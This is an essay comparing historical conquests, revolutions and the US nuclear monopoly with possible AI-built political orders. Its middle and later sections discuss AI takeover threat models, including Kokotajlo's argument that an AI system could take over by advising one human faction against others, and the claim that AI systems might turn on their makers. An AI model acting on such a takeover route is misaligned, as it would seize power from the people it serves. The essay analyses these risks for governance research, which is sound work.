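The Qin government divided the empire into commanderies, and those into counties, and sent officials to run them in place of hereditary lords. It imposed one script, one coinage and one set of weights and measures. The conquest was fast, but *The Creation of Empire*, by the historian Michael Puett, describes how Qin expanded a state system that had developed over the previous century.

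The rebels first tried a looser arrangement in which Xiang Yu, the strongest of them, ruled over more than a dozen subordinate kings. One of these kings, Liu Bang, defeated him and founded the Han dynasty in 202 BC. He brought back only part of the Qin system. According to TheCollector's *An Overview of the Qin and Han Chinese Dynasties*, he restored commanderies in the western half of the empire and gave kingdoms in the east to relatives and followers. Seven of the kings revolted in 154 BC, and after defeating them the emperors gradually took direct control of the east. Puett finds that by the reign of Emperor Wu (141–87 BC) the state largely resembled the one Qin had created.

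The system was useful to whoever controlled it. UEN's *The Han Dynasty, 202 BCE* describes how county magistrates collected taxes, registered the population, conscripted soldiers and organised public works. They answered to commandery officials, who answered to ministries at court. The First Emperor had used this system to extract so much labour that people revolted, whereas the early Han emperors lowered taxes and softened the laws. China still has counties today. A ruler who built a nationwide AI surveillance system might likewise fall within a few years and leave the system to a successor, who could be better or worse.

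Alexander of Macedon conquered even faster. He crossed into Asia in 334 BC and by 330 had destroyed the Persian Empire, which was about two centuries old. He inherited a superb army from his father and took over Persia's provinces, its taxes and some of its governors. When he died in 323 BC, his half-brother and his infant son became joint kings in name, while his generals fought over the territory. Within about fifteen years rivals had murdered both kings, and nobody reunited the empire.

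Some pieces of Alexander's empire lasted much longer than the whole. The family of Ptolemy, one of his generals, ruled Egypt until 30 BC, and the Seleucid dynasty held at least part of western Asia until the 60s BC. The Ptolemies governed through Egypt's ancient districts but brought in Greek-speaking officials. Greek remained a language of administration there until after the Arab conquest in the seventh century AD, nearly a thousand years after Alexander's death.

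China may have reunited more easily because Qin had given every region the same offices and script, while Alexander left each province much as he had found it. But the Chinese states already had a great deal in common before Qin conquered them, unlike Macedonia, Egypt and Babylonia.

### The Spanish conquests as precedents for takeover

Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with six hundred men, sixteen horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. Two years later he held the Aztec capital. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro ambushed and captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who had felt safe because some forty thousand of his soldiers were nearby. Pizarro collected a huge ransom in gold, executed him anyway, and took Cuzco in 1533.

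Kokotajlo has used these conquests as precedents for an AI takeover. He adds a third, by the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized key ports around the Indian Ocean in the same period with about a thousand soldiers. He argues that a small force can conquer a vastly larger population even if the conquerors know little about the place and are fighting one another. Cortés, for example, had to defeat an expedition that his own superiors had sent to arrest him.

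Kokotajlo thinks better weapons only partly explain the conquests by Cortés and Pizarro. He doubts that five hundred local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He thinks the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had experience with this kind of conquest and their opponents did not. Pizarro, for example, could learn from Cortés. By analogy, an AI system might not need miraculous new technology to take over. It could advise one human faction against the others and end up in charge of the winners.

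One critic replied that the main cause was disease. Smallpox had probably killed the previous Inca emperor and his heir, which set off the civil war that Atahualpa had just won. The critic argued that a society that has lost most of its people has largely stopped functioning, so its defeat shows little about small forces and large empires. Kokotajlo answered that even a 90% loss would have left the Spaniards heavily outnumbered, and that disease did not help Albuquerque. For a while he limited his claim to times of chaos and disruption, but he dropped the limit after reading more history. A fast takeoff would probably be such a time, so the limited claim would still have applied to it.

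Neither side's numbers fit Mexico well. The 90% figure describes roughly a century of epidemics, most of which came after the conquest. Cortés also had tens of thousands of local allies by the final siege, so the Spaniards were a small part of the army that won. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* reports that historians credit a combination of causes, including Spanish boldness, guns and horses, and divisions within both empires. The local allies and internal divisions make the conquests less astonishing as military feats, but they support Kokotajlo's point that a newcomer can win by exploiting other people's quarrels.

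Cortés ruled a feudal-style lordship over thousands of square miles until his wealth and popularity led the Spanish crown to curtail his power, according to Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés*. Supporters of a rival conquistador murdered Pizarro in 1541. By the middle of the century, systematic colonial government had replaced the conquistadors, according to the World History Encyclopedia. The crown could push them aside because they relied on Spain for legal titles, reinforcements and trade. A company or an AI system that took over the world would not depend on an outside power that could remove it.

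Spanish rule did enormous harm, but it lasted about three centuries, partly because it inherited working empires. Local lords went on collecting tribute, now for the Spaniards. In Peru the Spaniards turned the Incas' rotating labour service into forced labour in the silver mines, which continued until 1812. The later epidemics probably also helped Spanish rule last, because they left fewer people who could organise a revolt.

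### Meiji Japan

Japan changed quickly without a foreign conquest. In 1868, samurai from a few south-western domains overthrew the shogun in the emperor's name. Within three years they had replaced more than 250 domains with prefectures under central control. The new government introduced conscription in 1873, ended hereditary samurai stipends in 1876, and had a written constitution by 1889.

The reformers inherited an ancient throne, a fairly literate population, detailed tax registers and officials who had already run the domains. Dutch traders had also warned the shogun's government about the American naval expedition of 1853 before it arrived. Kokotajlo suggests that such knowledge helped Japan avoid the fate of the Aztecs and Incas, although he does not think it was the main reason.

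The samurai lost their privileges, and in 1877 an army of conscripts crushed a samurai revolt led by Saigō Takamori, who had helped found the new regime. The constitution lasted until 1947, two years after Japan's defeat in the Second World War. The throne, the prefectures and compulsory schooling still exist. The American occupiers rewrote the constitution and dissolved the army, but they governed mainly through Japan's existing ministries.

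Among these cases, Meiji Japan is the best evidence that fast reform can produce lasting institutions, at least when the reformers start with a functioning state. The new state taught nearly every child to read, but it also colonised Korea and invaded China.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and remained the only country with nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. It also had the world's largest economy, a large bomber fleet, and allies and bases on several continents. Even with these advantages, its nuclear lead did not secure lasting dominance, which suggests that a technological lead alone is not enough.

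The Soviet Union expanded its influence even during the four years when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Communists took full control of Czechoslovakia, and Stalin blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs once an international agency controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, and the talks failed.

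The American nuclear lead was smaller in practice than it looked. The United States had only about nine bombs in 1946 and about fifty in 1948, and its planners doubted that these would defeat the Soviet Union, whose army might meanwhile have overrun western Europe. By the time the American stockpile was large, the monopoly was ending. American leaders also did not want to start a preventive war, and voters wanted the troops home.

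Several hostile states built nuclear weapons and deterred one another, an outcome the philosopher Bertrand Russell had not expected. In the early 1950s he predicted that, unless something unforeseen happened, the century would end with human extinction, a collapse into barbarism or a single world government.

The alliances and institutions from the years of the American nuclear monopoly have lasted much longer than the monopoly itself. The United Nations dates from 1945 and NATO from April 1949, four months before the first Soviet nuclear test. They owed as much to American wealth and to fear of the Soviet Union as to the bomb.

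An AI lead could be easier to use than the nuclear lead was. Each bomb needed scarce uranium or plutonium, which took large factories months to produce, whereas a company can copy a finished AI system onto its existing chips within hours. The leader might therefore be able to use its advantage before rivals caught up, if it chose to.

### French reforms in Germany

French armies occupied much of western and northern Germany at various times between 1792 and 1815. They abolished serfdom and the guilds, which had controlled entry to most urban trades, and introduced a civil code that made people equal before the law. *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues, 2011) uses the occupation as a natural experiment and argues that the French chose territories for military and ideological reasons, not because those places were about to grow.

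The study covers 19 German territories from 1700 to 1900 and measures prosperity by the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000. West of the river Elbe, where the territories were most alike, this share rose from 12% in 1800 to 44% in 1900 in the occupied areas, and from 8% to 36% in the rest. The main estimate shows no benefit by 1850. By 1900, nineteen years of French rule was associated with about 12 percentage points more urbanisation. That estimate is imprecise, with a standard error about two-thirds of its size, and Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the positive effects are statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis.

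Critics doubt there was any benefit. Kopsidis and Bromley (2015), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, argued that the study had misdated the reforms and that the result disappears with the right dates. They think coal explains the pattern better, since mining took off in several regions shortly after 1840. Edwards (2021), in *Can Institutional Transplants Work?*, compared Prussian counties by teachers' incomes, wages, tax payments and industrial employment as well as urbanisation. Of the 238 counties that had been under French control, 204 were in the west, which was already more industrial before the French came. After allowing for regional differences like this, Edwards found no effect of French rule.

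The claim about growth is therefore weak, but the history of the reforms is still useful evidence about durability. The table uses Acemoglu and colleagues' dates, some of which Kopsidis and Bromley would dispute.

| Territory | Years of French rule | Ruler after 1815 | End of serfdom | End of guild control | Civil code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhineland | 19 | Prussia | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Westphalia | 6 | Prussia | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
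| Brunswick | 6 | Old dynasty | Reversed until 1834 | Reversed until 1864 | Dropped |
| Hesse-Kassel | 6 | Old dynasty | Reversed until 1832 | Reversed until 1869 | Dropped |
| Hanover | 3 | Old dynasty | Reversed until 1833 | Reversed until 1869 | Dropped |

Westphalia, Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel all spent six years under French rule, so the length of the occupation cannot explain why their reforms fared differently. The next ruler seems to have mattered most. Prussia had started to abolish serfdom and guild control in its own lands after France defeated it in 1806, so it had little reason to restore them in Westphalia. The dynasties that returned to Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel relied on the old institutions to justify their claim to rule.

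The Rhineland kept even the civil code. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute this to a new local elite, created by the reforms, that fought to preserve them after the French left. Nineteen years of French rule gave this elite more time to establish itself than six would have. The early winners of post-communist reform defended their gains in a similar way, but they were protecting a half-finished privatisation, while the Rhineland elite was protecting equality before the law.

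The reversals did not last either. The restored rulers abolished serfdom again within about twenty years. Guild control ended in Brunswick in 1864, and in Hanover and Hesse-Kassel in 1869, three years after Prussia annexed both. An order's enemies can therefore adopt its programme even after the order collapses. Acemoglu and colleagues add that even if the reforms helped the economy, they were imposed by force, and the occupation caused great suffering.

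### Families that recovered

China's Communist revolution set out to eliminate the advantages of the old elite. In the land reform around 1950, the new government took land from landlords and rich peasants and gave it to the poor. During the Cultural Revolution of 1966–76, it closed universities for years and treated descent from a landlord as a mark of shame.

Alberto Alesina, Marlon Seror and colleagues (2020) tested how well this worked in *Persistence through Revolutions*. They combined archival records of landholding with modern census and survey data that link people to the class labels their families received in the 1950s. This let them compare each generation of landlord and rich peasant families with the same generation of other families.

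China's revolution at first eliminated the old elite's economic advantage. The elite's children earned 18% less than others of their generation, according to *Riches to Rags and Back Again*, NBER's summary of the research. But the grandchildren earned about 17% more than their contemporaries. They also worked harder, cared more about education and were less troubled by inequality. Alesina and his colleagues conclude that families passed on values and attitudes even when they could not pass on property. One of NBER's examples is Guangyu Huang, a landlord's grandson who collected trash as a child and later became one of China's richest men by founding an electronics company.

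*People versus Places* (Shiue and Keller, 2025) uses family genealogies from central China to follow elite families after the fall of the Ming dynasty in 1644. These families lost influence immediately, but their descendants regained it under the Qing dynasty. Families that had suffered more from the destruction put more effort into preparing their sons for the civil service examinations. The most devastated regions did not recover in the same way. Families could take their advantage with them because it depended on what parents taught their children.

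These studies cannot fully separate upbringing from other things families share, such as inherited ability or useful relatives. The Communist case also depended on a change of policy. The government restored competitive university entrance in 1977 and began to allow private business soon afterwards. Both changes rewarded the habits that the old families had preserved. Without those reforms, the grandchildren might have had no advantage.

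The First Emperor's institutions outlasted the Qin dynasty, whereas the Communist Party has ruled since 1949 but the economic equality it imposed has faded. The old landlords never got their estates back, but their grandchildren have returned to prosperity. Whether that is welcome depends on whether one sees it as a reward for effort or as the return of inherited privilege.

### A slow founding

Knights and townsmen first joined an English parliament of barons and bishops in 1265. By the mid-1300s, kings usually needed parliament's consent to raise taxes. The Bill of Rights of 1689 barred them from suspending laws or keeping a peacetime army without parliament's consent. In 1834 a king dismissed a government for the last time. Nobody planned the whole sequence, and each generation inherited a parliament that already had a recognised role.

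This slow history also included a fast founding. In 1649 parliament's army had Charles I executed, and the remaining members of parliament abolished the monarchy and the House of Lords. Army officers wrote a constitution in 1653 that made Oliver Cromwell head of state. A second constitution replaced it in 1657, Cromwell died the next year, and the monarchy returned in 1660. The republic lasted 11 years, even less than the Qin dynasty. Some of its useful measures survived, including a tax on everyday goods and the end of the feudal payments that landowners had owed the king.

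The settlement of 1689 also took only months, but it lasted. It kept the monarchy, both houses of parliament and the courts, and changed the rules governing relations between them. This suggests that whether a founding lasts may depend more on how much it tries to replace than on how quickly it happens.

Slow growth did not guarantee survival. France's Estates-General also began as a medieval assembly, in 1302, but kings did not summon it between 1614 and 1789. Parliament lasted, but that did not make it just. It excluded Catholics until 1829 and protected the slave trade for more than a century.

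### Which layers last

| Case | Speed | Inherited | Soon ended | Lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin | Conquest in 9 years | A century-old administrative system | The dynasty, after 15 years | Counties, a common script and the office of emperor |
| Alexander | Defeat of Persia in 4 years | Macedonia's army, Persia's provinces and taxes | The united empire and his family | Successor kingdoms for over two centuries, and Greek for nearly a thousand years |
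| Spanish conquests | About 2 years each | Tribute and labour systems, local lords | Both native empires, then the conquistadors' own power | Spanish rule for three centuries, language and religion until today |
| Meiji Japan | Main reforms in about 20 years | Throne, officials and tax registers | Domains and samurai privileges | Prefectures, throne and schooling |
| US nuclear monopoly | Bomb built in about 3 years | Industry, bombers and allies | The monopoly, after 4 years | Alliances and the United Nations |
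| French reforms in Germany | 3 to 19 years of occupation | Local laws that differed widely | French rule and, in some states, the reforms | The Rhineland's civil code, until 1900 |
| Communist China | Land reform in a few years | A large, centralised state | Landlords' property | Party rule and family advantages |
| English parliament | Nearly 6 centuries | Royal councils and courts | The republic of 1649–60 | Parliament and the monarchy |

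In most of these cases the founder's personal power ended first, because it depended on one person's life and on followers who could find another leader. Offices and tax systems lasted longer, because whoever won the next struggle also needed revenue and soldiers. Napoleon's system of prefects survived him for the same reason. Languages and family habits often lasted longest, because they existed in millions of households that no new ruler could quickly reorganise.

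This ordering is only a tendency. The Chinese Communist Party has outlasted much of the equality it imposed, and the civil code survived in the Rhineland but not in neighbouring Westphalia. A reform was most likely to survive a change of ruler if the next ruler had a use for it or its beneficiaries were strong enough to defend it.

These cases show no simple relationship between speed and durability. The regimes that Qin, Alexander and Cromwell built quickly soon collapsed, but the institutions left by the Meiji reformers and the equally fast English settlement of 1689 still exist. The more durable foundings changed or took over a working state, and most of them did not depend on a single leader. In all the cases, though, officials could transfer their loyalty when a ruler fell. An administration of AI systems that obeyed only one ruler could not do that, so it would have to keep him in power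 or fall with him.

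## What historical analogies can and cannot show

Nobody has yet built a political order on advanced AI, so predictions about how long one would last often rely on comparisons with empires, revolutions and earlier technologies. FPRI, a foreign-policy institute in Philadelphia, warned in a 2016 essay that two historical situations almost always have more differences than similarities. The differences are even greater when one of the situations involves advanced AI.

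### Few cases, and links between them

Levitsky and Way found only 20 social revolutions since 1900, and many of those were connected. The Bolsheviks gave later revolutionaries a model to copy, and the Soviet Union armed or financed several of them. When communist rule collapsed in Europe, three long-lived revolutionary regimes ended within two years. Statisticians allow for such links by calculating an effective number of cases:

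*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

If the outcomes of any two historical cases have a correlation of only 0.2, 20 cases provide about as much information as four independent ones. Some comparisons rest on even less evidence. For example, only one country has ever had a monopoly on nuclear weapons.

### Which orders people remember

People tend to remember the orders that lasted. In 1919 revolutionaries declared soviet republics in Bremen, Bavaria and Slovakia, and none lasted much more than four weeks. Someone who judges revolutionary communist governments by the better-known Soviet Union will overestimate how long they last.

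Uneven records can also create a false link between speed and durability. Suppose there were 100 fast foundings and 100 slow ones, and half of each group failed early. Historians know of every founding that lasted. They also know of 40 of the 50 fast failures, because these involved wars, which leave plenty of records. They know of only 10 of the 50 slow failures, because a slow founding that fails may look like only a council that stopped meeting. Among the cases on record, 56% of fast foundings and 83% of slow ones lasted, even though speed made no difference.

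### Founders did not choose their speed at random

Orders founded quickly tend to follow war or collapse, which can shorten an order's life however quickly it was founded. Suppose an order founded in peacetime has an 80% chance of lasting 50 years and one founded after a war has a 40% chance, regardless of speed. If four-fifths of fast foundings follow a war but only one-fifth of slow ones do, 48% of the orders founded quickly and 72% of those founded slowly will last 50 years, a difference due entirely to war.

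Germany shows how hard it is to separate the causes of a constitution's durability. Its National Assembly wrote the Weimar constitution in under six months in 1919, and a council wrote West Germany's Basic Law in about eight months in 1948–49. Both followed a lost war, but the first failed after 14 years and the second is still in force. The Allied occupation, American aid and the memory of Weimar may all have contributed to the difference, and two cases cannot show how much each mattered. Even natural experiments can fail to separate causes, as with the French occupation of German territories after the French Revolution, because the occupied areas were already more industrial than the rest.

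### The pace of human thought

Even the fastest changes in the past were limited by how quickly people could think and travel. Ceaușescu lost power in Romania within about a week of the first protests, but the generals who abandoned him could think no faster than he could. In a takeoff, one side might have AI systems that work through problems a hundred times faster than people do, and so could do nearly two years' worth of human thinking in a week.

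Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that society would change more slowly than such figures suggest, because people would still think at their usual speed. He also said that advice from fast AI systems would make people change faster than they do now. No historical case has that mixture of speeds. Extrapolating from the closest cases is also risky, because Taagepera doubted most of his figures for empires that rose in 20 years or less, and a six-month takeoff would be one-fortieth as long as that.

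### Causes of collapse that AI might remove

More and better cases would reduce most of these problems, but they would not solve a deeper one. Past orders ended through causes that advanced AI might remove, such as the deaths of rulers and the disloyalty of soldiers. Charles II of Spain died childless in 1700, which led to a 13-year European war over his succession. The war might not have happened if Charles had not aged.

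An order's hazard rate is the sum of the risks from each cause. If *h* is the historical rate, *f* the share of it that AI removes and *n* the new yearly risk that AI brings, the rate for an AI-built order is

*h*(1 − *f*) + *n*

The empires Arbesman studied had a hazard rate of about 0.45% a year. The table shows how long an order would last on average if its hazard rate started at that level.

| Share of old risk that AI removes | No new risk | New risk of 1% a year |
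|---|---|---|
| None | 220 years | 69 years |
| 90% | 2,200 years | 96 years |
| 99% | 22,000 years | 100 years |

Historical data can supply *h*, but not *f* or *n*, which account for nearly all the variation in the table. Even complete data on every past empire would therefore leave the answer almost as uncertain as before.

New technology can make a long record of durability misleading. No army had broken through the land walls of Constantinople in a thousand years of sieges, but that record was a poor guide to the siege of 1453, when the Ottomans broke through with the help of large cannon.

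### The roulette wheel

In a Forethought essay, MacAskill responds to people who doubt that any order could last for thousands of years because human affairs have always changed. He compares history to a roulette ball, which always comes to rest in the end. He also compares it to a ball rolling over hilly ground, which may change speed and direction many times before it settles in a valley.

Past upheaval does not prove that upheaval will continue. It might never end, or it might end when there is little left to invent. Both theories predict constant change up to now, so 5,000 years of recorded upheaval cannot favour either. The record is evidence against the theory that societies settle into a lasting order at random, whatever their technology. If the chance of settling were 5% per century, the chance of going 50 centuries without settling would be only about 8%.

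The roulette analogy shows that a civilisation could settle into a lasting order, but not that it will do so soon. Croupiers can roughly predict when the ball will stop because they have watched thousands of spins, but nobody has watched a civilisation settle. The ball also stops because friction slows it and nobody pushes it again, whereas each major invention has given human affairs another push. We can't tell from the analogy how many more such inventions are to come.

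MacAskill therefore needs separate reasons to think that the causes of change are fading. One is that people might gain control over what later generations believe. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. Moral progress may work the same way, and it could stop if people designed their successors to share their views. People might also alter their own minds. A believer could choose to become so certain of a religion that no evidence could change their mind. These possibilities make lasting values more plausible, but they do not show when values would stop changing. Lasting values would also preserve a generation's moral errors along with its insights.

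### A catalogue of takeovers

A January 2026 essay describes thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong and pairs each with historical precedents. The section on takeovers includes Cortés, Pizarro, the Norman conquest of England and the Bolshevik seizure of Petrograd. Another section covers forces that turned on the rulers they served, such as Rome's Praetorian Guard, which auctioned off the imperial throne, and Egypt's Mamluks, slave soldiers who replaced the dynasty that had bought them.

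These cases show that a small, well-coordinated group can take over a much larger society, and that armed servants can become masters. One clear example of each is enough to show that it is possible. But the cases don't show how often such attempts succeed, because the essay lists mainly successes. A list of ten successful takeovers would look the same whether there had been 20 attempts or 10,000.

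Its sections on takeovers and hired forces leave out many cases that went the other way:

- Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men. Only four are known to have survived.
- A Portuguese army invaded Morocco in 1578. The Moroccans destroyed it, and Portugal's king died in the battle.
- Right-wing troops seized Berlin in 1920 but gave up after about four days, because workers went on strike and many civil servants refused to cooperate.
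- Most of the pope's Swiss Guards died defending him when an imperial army sacked Rome in 1527.

One of the essay's own examples, the 2023 march on Moscow by Russia's Wagner Group, also failed. The group called off the march within a day, and its leader died in a plane crash two months later. About half of all coup attempts since 1950 have failed.

Including failed takeovers among the historical cases would still not give a probability for an AI takeover. The Berlin coup failed because the plotters needed people who refused to work for them, and a superintelligent system might not need people. The failures are useful mainly for identifying what stopped earlier attempts and asking whether it would stop an AI.

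### A procedure for using analogies

The historian Ernest May complained that policymakers usually seize on the first analogy that comes to mind and never test it. In 1956, for example, the British prime minister Anthony Eden compared Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal to Hitler's early moves, in a letter urging President Eisenhower to support military action. May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt proposed a remedy in their book *Thinking in Time* (1986). Joe Donato (2024), in *A Framework for Foresight*, describes its main steps:

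- List what is known about the present situation, what is unclear and what people merely presume.
- List how the past case resembles the present one and how it differs. May thought that anyone who could not find at least three points of each should discuss the comparison further.
- Ask what new evidence would change a presumption. Neustadt and May called this Alexander's question, after a doctor who asked it before the American swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976.
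- State the odds of the expected outcome, as if placing a bet.
- Work out which past events have shaped the outlook of the people and organisations involved, a step they called placement.

Neustadt and May's best example of good practice is the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy and his advisers considered comparisons with the Berlin blockade and the Suez crisis and dropped them as unhelpful. They kept the comparison between a surprise air strike on Cuba and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, and it helped persuade Kennedy not to order the strike.

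Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) uses the American decisions about Vietnam in 1965 to argue that leaders think with analogies as well as using them to justify what they have already decided. Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, quotes Khong's list of six tasks that analogies perform: defining the situation, judging the stakes, suggesting a response, predicting whether it will succeed, judging whether it is right, and warning of its dangers. A poor analogy can therefore distort any of these steps, even if the leader sincerely wants to learn from the past.

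### Nuclear weapons and AI

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons already influence governments. According to Angry Planet's *The ‘AI as Nuclear Weapons’ Obsession*, President Trump and the US Department of Energy have repeatedly called American AI development "Manhattan Project 2.0". *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives three reasons for preferring the nuclear precedent: the stakes are comparable, hostile superpowers verified agreements, and AI researchers already know the basic ideas. Researchers' familiarity with these ideas makes the comparison convenient but is not evidence that it is accurate.

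Private companies build the leading AI systems, and the best downloadable models trail those systems by months. The United States and China are the main rivals. It is unclear how long a takeoff would last and whether it would give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. Many people assume that whoever builds the most powerful AI will control it.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The most common similarities in these works are that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and could do harm on a global scale. Advanced chips are also a scarce input that governments can try to control, as they do uranium. Kokotajlo says in an earlier 80,000 Hours interview that governments will eventually see a rival's intelligence explosion much as they would see a hostile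 neighbour's nuclear programme.

Kokotajlo names two differences between nuclear weapons and AI that bear on what kind of order would follow. The first is that nuclear weapons are unlikely to harm the country that owns them, whereas he thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on their makers under current conditions. The second is that a president cannot use a nuclear arsenal to become dictator, while superintelligence would be extremely effective in domestic politics. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) emphasises how cheaply AI models spread once released. Hatz's review adds that governments controlled nuclear technology from early on and that software is harder to inspect than uranium.

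| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger to the owner | Mainly accidents | Systems might escape control | A leader has a reason for restraint even without a rival |
| Use in domestic politics | Very little | Potentially decisive | Winning the race could end the winner's own constitution |
| Copying | Needs rare materials and large plants | Needs the model's files and enough chips | A monopoly could end through one theft |
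| Builders | Governments | Mostly companies | A treaty between states may not bind those in charge |

The contrast in the first row is partly one of degree. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which nearly exploded. But such an accident would have destroyed an area, not taken over the country.

Nuclear weapons have helped weaker states survive. As Sam Winter-Levy explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast, a contest between nuclear powers depends less on who is stronger than on who is more willing to risk escalation. Anyone who expects this to remain true after an AI takeoff should say what would change their mind. An AI system that could find every hidden missile and submarine would be one reason to reconsider. Nikita Lalwani questioned whether a president would trust such a system enough to act on it, so evidence about leaders' trust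 in AI matters as well as evidence about its ability.

The American nuclear monopoly of 1945–49 did not bring lasting dominance. To see how much this one case should count, suppose we start out undecided between two theories. In one, a large technological lead brings lasting dominance 70% of the time, and in the other 10% of the time. The nuclear outcome is three times as likely under the second theory (90% against 30%), so our confidence in the first falls from 50% to 25%. If we think there is only an even chance that the nuclear case tells us anything about AI, our confidence falls only to roughly 38%. That is a modest change, and it depends on a judgement about relevance that we cannot get from the history.

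China's leaders may see an American offer to share AI in light of their own nuclear history. The Soviet Union promised to help China build a nuclear bomb but withdrew its help in 1959, and China tested its own bomb in 1964. Because of that experience, China's leaders may want their own AI programme whatever the terms of a deal.

Khong's list shows how the comparison could shape policy. "Manhattan Project 2.0" defines the situation as a race between states, with national survival at stake, and suggests a crash programme. Other people use the same history to propose an inspectorate for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency, so the analogy alone cannot show which policy is better. Predicting whether inspections would succeed requires examining chips and software, where the two cases differ most. The two sides may also disagree about whether a proposal is right. Hatz cites research concluding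 that the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control in 1946 because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. On dangers, she cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and infers that AI secrets would leak too, so rivals would stay close behind and a leader would have little time for safety research.

Kokotajlo thinks the American-Soviet alliance of the Second World War is a better precedent for Plan A. Officials from the two countries coordinated constantly, although their governments distrusted each other and the Soviets were spying on the American bomb project. He imagines hundreds of officials in Washington and Beijing in daily contact, rather than a treaty that each side applies on its own. However, the wartime allies had a common enemy, and they became rivals soon after defeating it.

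### What the historical record can settle

A single case can refute a universal claim. Meiji Japan refutes the claim that institutions founded quickly never last, and the decline of France's Estates-General refutes the claim that slow growth guarantees survival.

Historical cases can also suggest mechanisms to look for. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that analogies have long helped people make discoveries. According to Hatz's review, the shock of the atomic bomb opened a brief period, from about 1944 to 1951, when governments seriously discussed giving up control of a decisive weapon. A sudden advance in AI might create a similar opening, and a gradual one might not. Whether it would is a question for research on AI and politics, but few people might think to ask it without the nuclear case.

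Historically, some parts of an order, such as tax systems and languages, tend to persist. This pattern is more likely to hold with AI where the reasons for it still apply. A new ruler would still need revenue, but AI officials might be unable to change sides as human officials did.

Historical analogies cannot give the probability that an AI-built order would last a century or a million years. Estimating that probability requires judging which causes of collapse AI would remove and which it would add, based mainly on evidence about AI systems and the people who control them.
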